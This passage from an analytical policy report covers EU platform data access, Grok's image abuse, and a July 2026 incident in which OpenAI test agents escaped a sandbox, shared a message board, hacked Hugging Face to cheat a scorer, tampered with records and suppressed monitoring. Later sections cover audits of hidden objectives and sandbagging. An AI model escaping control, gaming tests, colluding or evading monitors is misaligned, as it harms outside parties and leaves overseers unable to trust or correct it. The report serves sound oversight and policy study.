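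The company can ask for changes on the grounds that it does not have the data, or that access would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, such as trade secrets. If the regulator rejects the objection, the company can propose mediation at its own expense, though the regulator may decline. Appointing a mediator can take 20 working days and the mediation another 40. The time limits in the procedure alone add up to 140 working days, or more than six months, and the company can also go to court at any point. A researcher who wants to study an election while it is happening will usually get the data too late.

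Catalina Goanta, Adriana Iamnitchi and a colleague applied on the first day for TikTok data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. The Irish regulator refused on 19 February 2026, finding that they had failed five of seven requirements. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don't succeed*, explain that they had not even proved that they were researchers, because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish authority. They had applied through the Dutch regulator, whose assessment turned out to be non-binding. They mostly blame themselves for treating a legal procedure like a grant application, although they had also applied before the regulators published much of their guidance.

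Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, reported from a conference in mid-September that they had approved none.

### How X closed its data, and who sued whom

Twitter used to let academics download posts in bulk for free through its API, a software interface. X ended this free access in 2023 but continued to sell access (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Its terms of use also prohibited scraping, or automatically collecting posts from the website.

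In July 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, partly for scraping the platform. The campaign group had published reports on hate speech there. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in March 2024, concluding that X wanted to punish the group for what it had said. X also sued Media Matters, a media watchdog, over a report on advertisements that appeared beside extremist posts.

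Researchers sued X as well. Democracy Reporting International (DRI), a Berlin non-profit, applied in April 2024 for data on Germany's coming federal election, and X refused that November. Euronews (2025) reported that DRI went to court on 4 February 2025 and that within 72 hours a Berlin court ordered X to provide the data. The court lifted the order after a hearing in May. It agreed that DRI could rely on the DSA but found that the group had waited too long to claim urgency, according to heise online's *Data access for researchers*.

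For Hungary's 2026 election, DRI gave X short deadlines and sued as soon as X refused. The lower court ruled that it had no jurisdiction, which would have left researchers to sue in Ireland, where litigation is expensive. On 17 February 2026 Berlin's higher court overturned that ruling and ordered X to provide free access without quotas until 30 June. It rejected X's arguments that only individuals could be researchers and that DRI was an activist organisation.

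Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026), in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*, believe this is the first time any court has recognised such a right. They work for DRI and the association that backed its lawsuit. They acknowledge that other German courts need not follow the decision. The right is also expensive to use if every refusal means another lawsuit.

### The fine of December 2025

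The Commission opened formal proceedings against X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million on 5 December 2025, the first penalty under the DSA. Of this, €40 million was for data access violations and the rest was for misleading paid checkmarks and an inadequate ad archive. The Commission found that X accepted only 4.7% of researchers' requests. According to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*, the decision also established that platforms may not use prices to restrict research, reject applicants because of their affiliation or location, or ban scraping by contract.

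X appealed to the EU's General Court in February 2026, alleging an "incomplete and superficial investigation" (Newsmax, *Musk's X Challenges EU Fine in First DSA Court Appeal*, 2026). In September the U.S. Justice Department applied to support the appeal (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026).

X still had to propose remedies while the appeal was pending. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to screen applications faster, provide data for free and stop prohibiting eligible researchers from scraping public data. X has until mid-January 2027 to carry out the plan and must then submit an independent audit. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) acknowledges that the board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient, largely because of the audit measures.

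The board had reason to worry about the audit. The DSA already requires yearly outside audits of risk management, and X received the only critical report in the first round. X then changed auditors, according to *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026). Before the experiment in Gujarat, factories there could also change auditors.

### How many requests succeed, and what researchers receive

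The DSA40 Collaboratory, a German initiative, tracks data access applications that researchers choose to report. WIRED's *Big Tech Accused of Stonewalling European Social Media Researchers* (2026) reports that 20 of the 46 applications it tracked were approved and 14 were rejected. X received 23 of the 46 and rejected 11, and *X's Data Access Remedies* (Samuel, 2026) reports that X granted none of them direct access. All 20 approvals therefore came from other platforms, which rejected only three applications, and all 12 unresolved applications were at X. The sample is small and omits researchers who gave up without reporting their applications. TikTok told WIRED that it had approved 130 applications in the EU in the second half of 2025.

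Researchers whose access is approved may still not get useful data. Bekavac and Palmieri describe a test that used dummy accounts during the 2024 American and 2025 German elections. The team recorded every post that Instagram and TikTok showed these accounts, then looked for the same posts in the companies' research tools. Instagram's tool left out 49% of them because the people who posted them had too few followers. On TikTok, between 18% and 23% of posts became unavailable to researchers within weeks, often because they had broken the platform's rules, and the rate was roughly double for political content. TikTok's tool also supplied only 32 of the 186 data fields that TikTok's website sends to a user's browser, and the missing fields included moderation labels.

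Someone studying harmful content would therefore miss many of the posts that mattered most. The team could measure the gap only because it had scraped the feeds itself, so X's promise on scraping may prove more useful than its promise of faster screening. But X has promised only to remove the ban from its terms, and it could still block scrapers technically. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok were also failing to give researchers adequate access, according to EU Reporter's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025).

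### Grok and the undressed photographs

Grok, a chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, is built into X. On 31 December 2025, after Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, users began telling Grok to undress women and children in real photographs. X did not restrict the feature until 8 January, according to The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*. Even then, it only limited the feature to paying subscribers.

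Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok on the weekend of 10 January, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January. On 14 January X announced measures to stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. The Commission opened an investigation on 26 January. According to Ta Nea's *Στο στόχαστρο της Κομισιόν η πλατφόρμα Χ του Ιλον Μασκ* (2026), an official said that X's changes had not resolved the Commission's concerns.

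Outside pressure changed a deployed AI product within about two weeks. It is unclear how much the DSA contributed. Both changes came before the Commission opened its formal investigation, but it had fined X only a month earlier for other breaches of the DSA. Ta Nea attributes the second change to pressure from European regulators. The bans in Asia and the bad publicity also put pressure on X.

Outsiders could measure the harm because Grok posted its pictures publicly on X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which X had sued, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in less than two weeks, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. Nobody outside the company could have made such an estimate if people had used a private chat.

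The DSA was supposed to catch the problem earlier by requiring platforms to assess the risks of a major new feature before they introduce it. The Commission is investigating whether X met this duty, among others, according to Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026). Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. One of them classified the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". X had decided for itself what the rule covered, as New York's employers had. Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or closely enough related that X had to include it, and wants the Commission to say so.

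The investigation still had no outcome on 3 December 2026, more than ten months after it began. An EU ban on AI tools that digitally undress people took effect the same week. Vergnolle doubts that new prohibitions help more than enforcing existing ones.

### Privacy, trade secrets and free speech

Platforms say that their data is sensitive and that researchers might mishandle it. The worry has a precedent in Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained its Facebook data through an academic. For public data, the usual reply is that platforms already sell it. Bekavac and Palmieri point out that X offered equivalent access to anyone who paid $5,000 a month, so the data could hardly be too private for vetted researchers. This reply is much weaker for internal data, such as a person's viewing history. Vetting and secure environments have to protect that data, but they also make access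 slow.

Companies can object that the data contains trade secrets, but under the delegated regulation commercial considerations justify changing how researchers get the data and do not automatically justify refusing it. If the data never leaves a secure environment, other scholars may be unable to check the study.

X and its American supporters call the fine censorship. Their more serious argument is that a platform with one set of rules worldwide may restrict lawful speech everywhere to satisfy the EU. That could apply to the DSA's vague duty to reduce risks to "civic discourse". The argument has little to do with Article 40, since letting someone study posts does not remove any. X's lawyers argued in Berlin that DRI's research was itself a way to interfere in elections, but the court treated foreign manipulation as a legitimate subject of research. Researchers also have free-speech worries.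 Alvarado Rincón and colleagues report that a committee of the U.S. House of Representatives has published the names of European disinformation researchers.

### Whether anything is safer

No research team was known to have received internal data by September 2026, so internal data had not led to any findings that could make a platform safer. Researchers have published studies based on public data, but there is no well-documented case of a platform changing its design because of findings from Article 40 access. So far, the right has most clearly affected access itself, through the Berlin judgment and the changes X has promised. Grok became somewhat safer after people counted images they could already see without using Article 40.

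The right will soon apply more directly to AI products. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, because it can search the web, and gave OpenAI until January 2027 to comply, according to National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act*. Researchers will then be able to request OpenAI's internal data on systemic risks, possibly including tests it ran before releasing a feature. Their applications will join the queue at the Irish regulator.

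## OpenAI's agent incident of July 2026 and California's reporting law

OpenAI runs many of its tests privately. In July 2026, AI models in one of these tests broke into another company's computers. California already required AI developers to report serious incidents, but the state said this one did not meet the law's threshold.

OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release. The models ran as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own with software tools, in an isolated environment (a sandbox) with some safeguards turned off. The agents escaped the sandbox, reached the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test. They took credentials and four private collections of code. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI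 After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that, according to Hugging Face, the only customer content they reached was five datasets that seemed to relate to such tests.

### What OpenAI knew, and when

The most detailed account of the weeks before the break-in is a technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date (2026) | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 8–26 May | Agents in training runs leave each other messages on a shared internal service, and some reach the internet | An internal team notices around 26 May |
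| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to agents that are probing the research network during a hacking test | On-call staff, who advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | The shared service has crashed, and staff find that agents had taken control of it | Incident responders |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests after repairs | Incident responders, whose leaders do not realise how much the agents are communicating |
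| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI, by its own account |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces a breach, and OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected | The public knows of the breach but not who caused it |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to Hugging Face credentials, and the two companies match their evidence | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its agents were involved | Everyone |

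Eight weeks passed between the first sighting and the announcement. Some people at OpenAI noticed parts of the problem and could have stopped the tests, but nobody connected what they had noticed. The company concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

Nobody outside could put them together either. On 6 July, OpenAI told JFrog, which makes the software behind the shared service, about a security flaw so that JFrog could fix it. Under the state's later reading of the law, OpenAI had no duty to tell any authority that agents had found and used the flaw.

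OpenAI and California disagree about how the company learned of its loss of control. In its lawsuit, the state says OpenAI claims to have learned of it only when Hugging Face informed it. According to OpenAI's report, the company's own alert on 19 July started the investigation, and it contacted Hugging Face the next day. That alert came six days after the break-in ended and three days after Hugging Face announced it.

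### The investigation that OpenAI invited

OpenAI asked two non-profits to study the agents' behaviour: METR, which measures what AI models can do, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Three people spent six days on site. They received about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' unedited reasoning, and spoke to staff. OpenAI had the right to redact their report. They took no payment, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of Redwood's researchers.

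They found that about 1,200 agents, each supposedly alone in its sandbox, had used a shared message board to help each other cheat on the test. About 700 of these joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, and the research model for most of the rest. The agents also tried to tamper with records of their actions, but seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people.

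The agreement with OpenAI limited the investigation to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, and almost all the data came from 7 to 13 July. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the quality of OpenAI's own inquiry and the planned repairs. The investigators therefore could not say whether OpenAI should have acted in May or June, which is close to the central question of California's lawsuit. They also did not see OpenAI's technical report before it came out, or check its claims.

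OpenAI's own review was much larger, covering millions of runs from training and testing. It found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board were among these 198. This suggests that impossible tasks drove much of the cheating, but outsiders cannot check the figures.

METR and Redwood were unpaid, so they had no fee to lose, unlike the auditors in Gujarat and the law firm that Cruise and GM hired after the San Francisco crash. But OpenAI chose them and decided which week they would study, and a group that hopes to be invited back has some reason to stay on good terms with the company. The law firm had a much wider brief and could establish which Cruise employees had known about the dragging and at what hour. METR and Redwood could describe what the agents did but not how OpenAI's managers responded.

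Greenblatt calls OpenAI's sharing of the models' raw reasoning an excellent precedent. The disclosure gave the public facts that no authority had obtained, and the figure of 700 agents later appeared in California's lawsuit. Hugging Face separately reconstructed the attack, recovering about 17,600 actions. Because OpenAI did not write this reconstruction, it is a partial check on what happened, but not on what OpenAI's staff knew.

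### The critics and OpenAI's reply

A coalition of 15 states demanded more transparency from OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* blamed the company for letting a model operate without adequate safeguards or oversight. The statement wrongly described the model as released, when OpenAI was still testing it, but its complaint about oversight was better supported. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), OpenAI admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

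OpenAI replied that the test conditions were unlike those of its products. It had turned off safeguards to measure the most its models could do. In OpenAI's own preliminary experiments after the incident, the instructions and software that accompany its coding product cut the agents' tendency to attack outside systems by more than 99%. Even if the figure is right, it is weak evidence about the risk that worried the critics, which comes from tests run without those protections.

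### What SB 53 requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law in September 2025, a year after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, have third parties audit their safeguards, and not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. SB 53 mainly requires disclosure from developers. It sets no safety standard and gives no official the power to halt a model.

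The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer", such as OpenAI, is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

Large developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they assess catastrophic risks, when they apply safeguards, how they use outside assessors and how they respond to incidents. It must also cover the risks of using models inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Developers write their own frameworks but must follow them. They must also review them every year and explain any significant change within 30 days.

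When a developer releases a new model, it has to publish a transparency report. A large developer must also use the report to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and describe how far outsiders took part in them. OpenAI never planned to release the research model behind most of the attack, so it would not have had to publish a report for that model. For internal models, a large developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of its risk assessments, normally every three months.

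Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The public cannot obtain the reports under the state's public records law.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. For a company just above the revenue threshold, that is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer must report but faces no fine under the Act for failing to do so.

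### A complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The duty to follow one's own framework had its first public test in February 2026, five months before the Hugging Face attack. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated as highly capable at hacking. It argued that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for such a model, in case the model acted against OpenAI's intentions, and that OpenAI had released it without them.

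OpenAI disputed this. It called the wording of its framework ambiguous and said the safeguards were necessary only when a model combined hacking ability with the ability to work autonomously for long periods, which it did not believe this model had.

The dispute shows a weakness in holding companies to rules they write themselves, since a company that writes an ambiguous rule can also offer the official interpretation. A court could reject that interpretation, but the Midas Project could not bring a case for penalties, because only the attorney general can do so under the Act.

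The complaint was about a different model from those in the July incident, and we cannot tell whether acting on it would have prevented the attack. OpenAI's explanation is still awkward in retrospect, because OpenAI describes the research model that led the attack as highly capable at hacking and trained to be persistent. In OpenAI's reading, that combination called for more protection.

### Why the hack did not count

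*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported the state's position that the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold. The Act's wording makes this easy to understand for three of the four kinds of incident it lists. The table also gives the bill's July 2025 wording, from *SB 53* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025).

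| What the Act counts | Wording in July 2025 | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury | No death or injury needed | Nobody was hurt |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about | Much the same, but with a threshold of 100 people rather than 50 | The damage was too small |
| Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury | Damage to money or property also counted | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt |
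| A model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | The deception was enough, without proof of increased risk | Open to argument |

Under the Act, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve certain conduct, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or a model's escape from its developer's control. The July attack involved both and fell short only in size, because nobody has reported damage anywhere near $1 billion. Nvidia agreed in September to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, so the attack evidently did not ruin the company. A fall in its share value would not have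 counted as damage.

The rule on deception is the hardest to apply. The agents tried to fool OpenAI's scorer and tamper with records. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception, so the exception for tests does not clearly apply. But METR and Redwood found few attempts to deceive people, and OpenAI said that none of the tampering it saw had affected the records its monitors relied on. A lawyer could also argue that tricking a scorer does not subvert a developer's "controls or monitoring". Still, the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that OpenAI itself called the attack a "warning shot", and it is hard to see how a warning shot would not show an increased risk. The state's conclusion is defensible, but the law's wording did not require it.

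The July 2025 wording would probably have covered the attack, since OpenAI lost control of its models and Hugging Face had to repair its systems and replace stolen credentials. By September, legislators had narrowed the bill to meet opponents' objections, according to a later analysis, also by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They limited some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm", dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Several technology trade groups had opposed the bill or demanded amendments, while Anthropic supported it.

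Part of the earlier wording survives in SB 53's separate chapter protecting employees who report dangers, where the definition of a critical safety incident still includes unauthorised access to weights that damages property. A theft of weights that damages property could therefore count as a critical safety incident under the rules protecting employees whose job is to guard against it, but not under the rules requiring companies to report incidents.

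The narrowing made little difference for the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July, so a report would have been due by 4 August, two weeks after the company disclosed the attack publicly. A wider definition would have mattered more for incidents that no victim had announced. By the time California sued, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 losses of control, according to IBTimes UK, but had told the state of more than 80. If the Act had covered all of these, OpenAI could have faced as much as $53 million in penalties for failing to report the 53 or more that were not public, or $530 million under the earlier maximum. Many of them may have done no damage, in which case they would not have counted even under the July wording.

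### The subpoena

In early September 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal inquiry into the attack, which he did not need SB 53 to do. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report, Bonta had already approved OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 in return for binding commitments, such as an internal committee to review each model's safety.

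The attorney general's office then served a subpoena, a legal order to hand over information, probably on 29 or 30 September. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says that the office served it "yesterday". The department first posted that announcement late on 30 September and revised it the next morning. Most of the press reported the subpoena on 1 October. The Los Angeles Times dates it to September, while another IBTimes UK article, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, dates it to October.

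Other authorities were also asking questions. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating the whole industry, and the Iowa attorney general was leading the 15 states' request for information, as Singh, in *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*, reported. (The EU's AI Office, which has its own powers over developers, also questioned OpenAI.)

According to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI answered the subpoena with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that described some of the incidents in general terms. The state says that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, reported that OpenAI denies stonewalling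 and says it briefed the department several times. Both accounts could be true, because a company can brief a regulator many times and still withhold the documents the regulator would need to check those briefings.

### The lawsuit of 16 November

California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco on 16 November. The complaint's title page cites two general statutes but not SB 53.

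One of the two laws is the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. California says that OpenAI told the public it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight, while knowing that its safeguards were inadequate and not always following its own policies. The other is the law of public nuisance, which California wrote into its Civil Code in 1872. A public nuisance harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that unsafe testing endangers anyone with a computer connected to the internet, and that the danger outweighs the social value of the tests.

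The complaint cites other incidents to show that the Hugging Face attack was not isolated. In June, agents gained access to non-public data from Australian government websites. On 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent allegedly escaped its sandbox during training and contacted an outside chatbot. The state also cites OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

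The figure of "over 80" losses of control comes from OpenAI, which decided what to count. It does not mean there were 80 successful attacks, although Bonta's statement that the attack was "only one of 80 known incidents" invites that misreading.

OpenAI says that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has found. Anthropic and Meta have both reported that their systems broke into places they should not have, according to NPR. OpenAI's complaint about being singled out may be fair, but it has a drawback as a legal defence, because California has to persuade a court that OpenAI could have foreseen the attack, and a problem familiar to every lab is easier to foresee. OpenAI also says that it has found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack, that it has published detailed reports, and that it has strengthened its safeguards.

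The state may find it harder to win the argument about the social value of testing. OpenAI turned off safeguards to find out what its models could do at their worst, and regulators and outside evaluators want that information too. If a court made such tests very risky for developers, they might run fewer of them and know less about their models. California can answer that it objects only to running the tests in an insecure sandbox with poor monitoring.

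The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once, the two defendants would owe a total of $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). The total could be far higher if the court counted each misleading statement or each customer misled, as California courts have sometimes done. The state also wants the court to order OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change its practices.

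Such an order could give outsiders something close to stop power over unsafe testing, which SB 53 does not provide. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that a judge could order better monitoring of agents and other safeguards. He also expects that the exchange of evidence before a trial could produce a fuller account of what happened. The lawsuit may therefore provide the documentary access that the subpoena did not, though a settlement before trial could keep much of the evidence private. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

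### What changed at OpenAI

| When | Change | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5–7 July | OpenAI takes the shared service offline, blocks the known routes out and resumes testing | An alert from its own systems |
| 20 July | It stops the hacking test and sharply reduces internet access from its research systems | Another internal alert, and matching evidence from Hugging Face |
| 23–29 July | It shuts down the research model and its close relatives and locks away their weights | The public announcement of 21 July |
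| 26 August | It publishes its account, with plans for stricter isolation, closer monitoring and a central incident team | Weeks of publicity and the 15 states' demand |
| By mid-November | It tells California about more than 80 losses of control | The state's investigation and subpoena |

The sequence does not prove that each pressure caused the change that followed. OpenAI might have shut the model down anyway, and Bonta's office says it had been involved since the start, so there may have been private pressure in July. But the most drastic step, which no law required, came within days of the attack becoming public and two months before the subpoena.

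Hugging Face had a large part in this because it detected the intrusion, announced it and held evidence that OpenAI could compare with its own. If the victim had been less competent, outsiders might have had to wait for OpenAI to disclose the incident. OpenAI's continuing review did lead to some voluntary disclosures. In late September the company said that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

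The clearest effect of compulsion was that the state learned of at least 53 more incidents than OpenAI had announced. It is less clear that either kind of pressure has made the testing safe. In July, OpenAI's monitoring took more than a week from the first moves towards Hugging Face to detect the agent. If the allegation about the 20 September escape is correct, monitoring detected the agent within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for two hours until human reviewers stepped in.

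In late September OpenAI and other leading AI companies also signed safety principles at the White House, committing them to "robust internal controls". The commitment is voluntary, and they face no legal penalty for breaking it.

### Proposals to reform AI incident reporting

California does not appear to have changed SB 53's definition of an incident since the attack. By the start of October, Newsom had signed two bills on AI safeguards and an executive order on AI oversight that calls for research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents. CBS News does not link either bill to the reporting threshold. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, still listed adequate reporting of serious incidents among the things California needs to ensure. The paper is also relevant outside California because New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

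Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, thinks Newsom should have signed SB 1047. It would have given developers 72 hours to report an event, such as a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, that demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. The Hugging Face attack would very probably have qualified, and perhaps the events of 5 July as well.

A harm threshold makes more sense in a law that punishes damage than in one meant to give early warning. SB 53's stated purpose includes alerting policymakers to risks, and the signs in May and June could have done that. Federal rules for driverless cars instead require a report whenever certain crashes occur. A similar rule for AI agents might require a report of any unauthorised access to a computer system outside the developer's own. Such access is easier to establish than "materially increased catastrophic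 risk", and the rule would have covered the Australian websites.

One objection to a low threshold is that it could overwhelm the Office of Emergency Services with trivial reports and lead developers to spend time on paperwork instead of repairs. Ziosi et al. treat how to sort incident reports as one of the main decisions California faces. The office could read reports on more than 80 incidents at one company, but the number would be larger if the law also covered failed attempts, and it would grow as companies ran more agents. One solution is to require a short notice for every escape and a full report only for those the office selects. Reports could also reveal security flaws before anyone has fixed them. This is a good reason for the law's confidentiality rules, but those rules also prevent researchers and the public from using the reports.

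Even with a clearer threshold, an AI developer would still decide for itself whether an escape was a "critical safety incident", just as New York's employers decide whether their rule applies to them. If the developer files nothing, the state cannot tell whether nothing happened or whether the company read the definition narrowly. To check, the state would need people inside the company or access to its logs, which SB 53 does not give the Office of Emergency Services. Laws that put outside evaluators or auditors inside companies are one way to address this.

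SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after "discovering" it but does not specify who has to discover it. At OpenAI, an internal team saw agents reach the internet in May, on-call staff saw them probing the network in June, and the leaders responsible for incidents did not understand the agents' messages even in July. If only the leaders' knowledge counts, a company whose staff do not pass on warnings gets more time to report. Starting the 15 days when any employee responsible for safety or security learns of the incident would remove that advantage.

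The Act's scheduled reviews will not settle these questions. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised annual summary of the critical incidents it has reviewed. Under the state's interpretation, the summary need not include the Hugging Face attack. By the same date, the Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. This requirement does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, so the legislature would have to consider changing the threshold on its own initiative.

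## Outside evaluators inside AI companies

Putting outsiders inside an AI company is one way to check what it reports. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. By December both companies had let some evaluators in, but on very different terms.

### What more access lets an auditor find

The most direct evidence that access matters comes from an experiment at Anthropic. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a language model an objective it would not reveal, then asked other researchers to find it (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025).

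The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The documents described flaws in these programs, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, even when it doesn't suit the dish. Further training taught the model to exploit many of the supposed flaws and to deny having any such aim. The model also exploited flaws that this second stage had left out, which suggested that it had acquired a general aim of pleasing reward models.

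Four teams had three days to find a model's objective, which had been hidden from them. Three could examine the model's weights and search its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only ask the model questions, and it failed. The successful teams questioned the model and searched its training data, and some also used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into pieces that people can label.

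One team's failure is weak evidence, because that team may have been less skilled or less lucky. The training data also contained documents that explicitly described the flaws, so anyone who found those documents had most of the answer. An objective that arose by accident in a commercial model would probably leave less obvious evidence.

Deeper access does not guarantee success either. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a similar contest in which some models deliberately underperformed on tests. The investigators could examine the models' internals and retrain them, but could not reliably tell the underperformers from the honest models. Retraining brought out the hidden ability, but it also improved some honest models, so improvement did not prove that a model had deliberately underperformed.

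Access also affects when an outsider can look. Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and nobody can test these procedures by questioning the model. Apollo was trying to become an embedded evaluator when it published this paper, but the dates of OpenAI's incident support its argument.

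### METR's pilot at four companies

A few months before that incident, METR tried to assess the risk from models that companies use internally. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The companies also shared non-public information about what their models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving.

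METR examined whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but could not have made it very hard to shut down. It expected that such deployments could become substantially harder to shut down within months.

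A good assessment does not help much if nobody has to act on it. OpenAI took part in the pilot and received a private report from METR, but its staff missed the early signs of the July attack on Hugging Face. The attack was not exactly the scenario METR had studied, but it was close enough to make the warning look sound.

The companies had less control over publication than in earlier arrangements, some of which had required METR to submit its reports for approval. They could decide whether their own non-public information could be released, but they had no right to approve the public report, which they received as a courtesy a week before its planned release.

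The companies kept other forms of influence. Any company could leave the pilot without public notice until it had approved its information for release, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It also left out some unflattering claims that it thought were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR says its work relies on good relationships with them.

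METR takes no funding from AI companies and relies on donations and public grants, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. In August 2026 it reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months. METR therefore avoids half of the conflict of interest that corrupted auditors in Gujarat, where factories both chose and paid their auditors. But a company can still decline to invite METR back, and without access it would have little to evaluate.

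### How much an audit can promise

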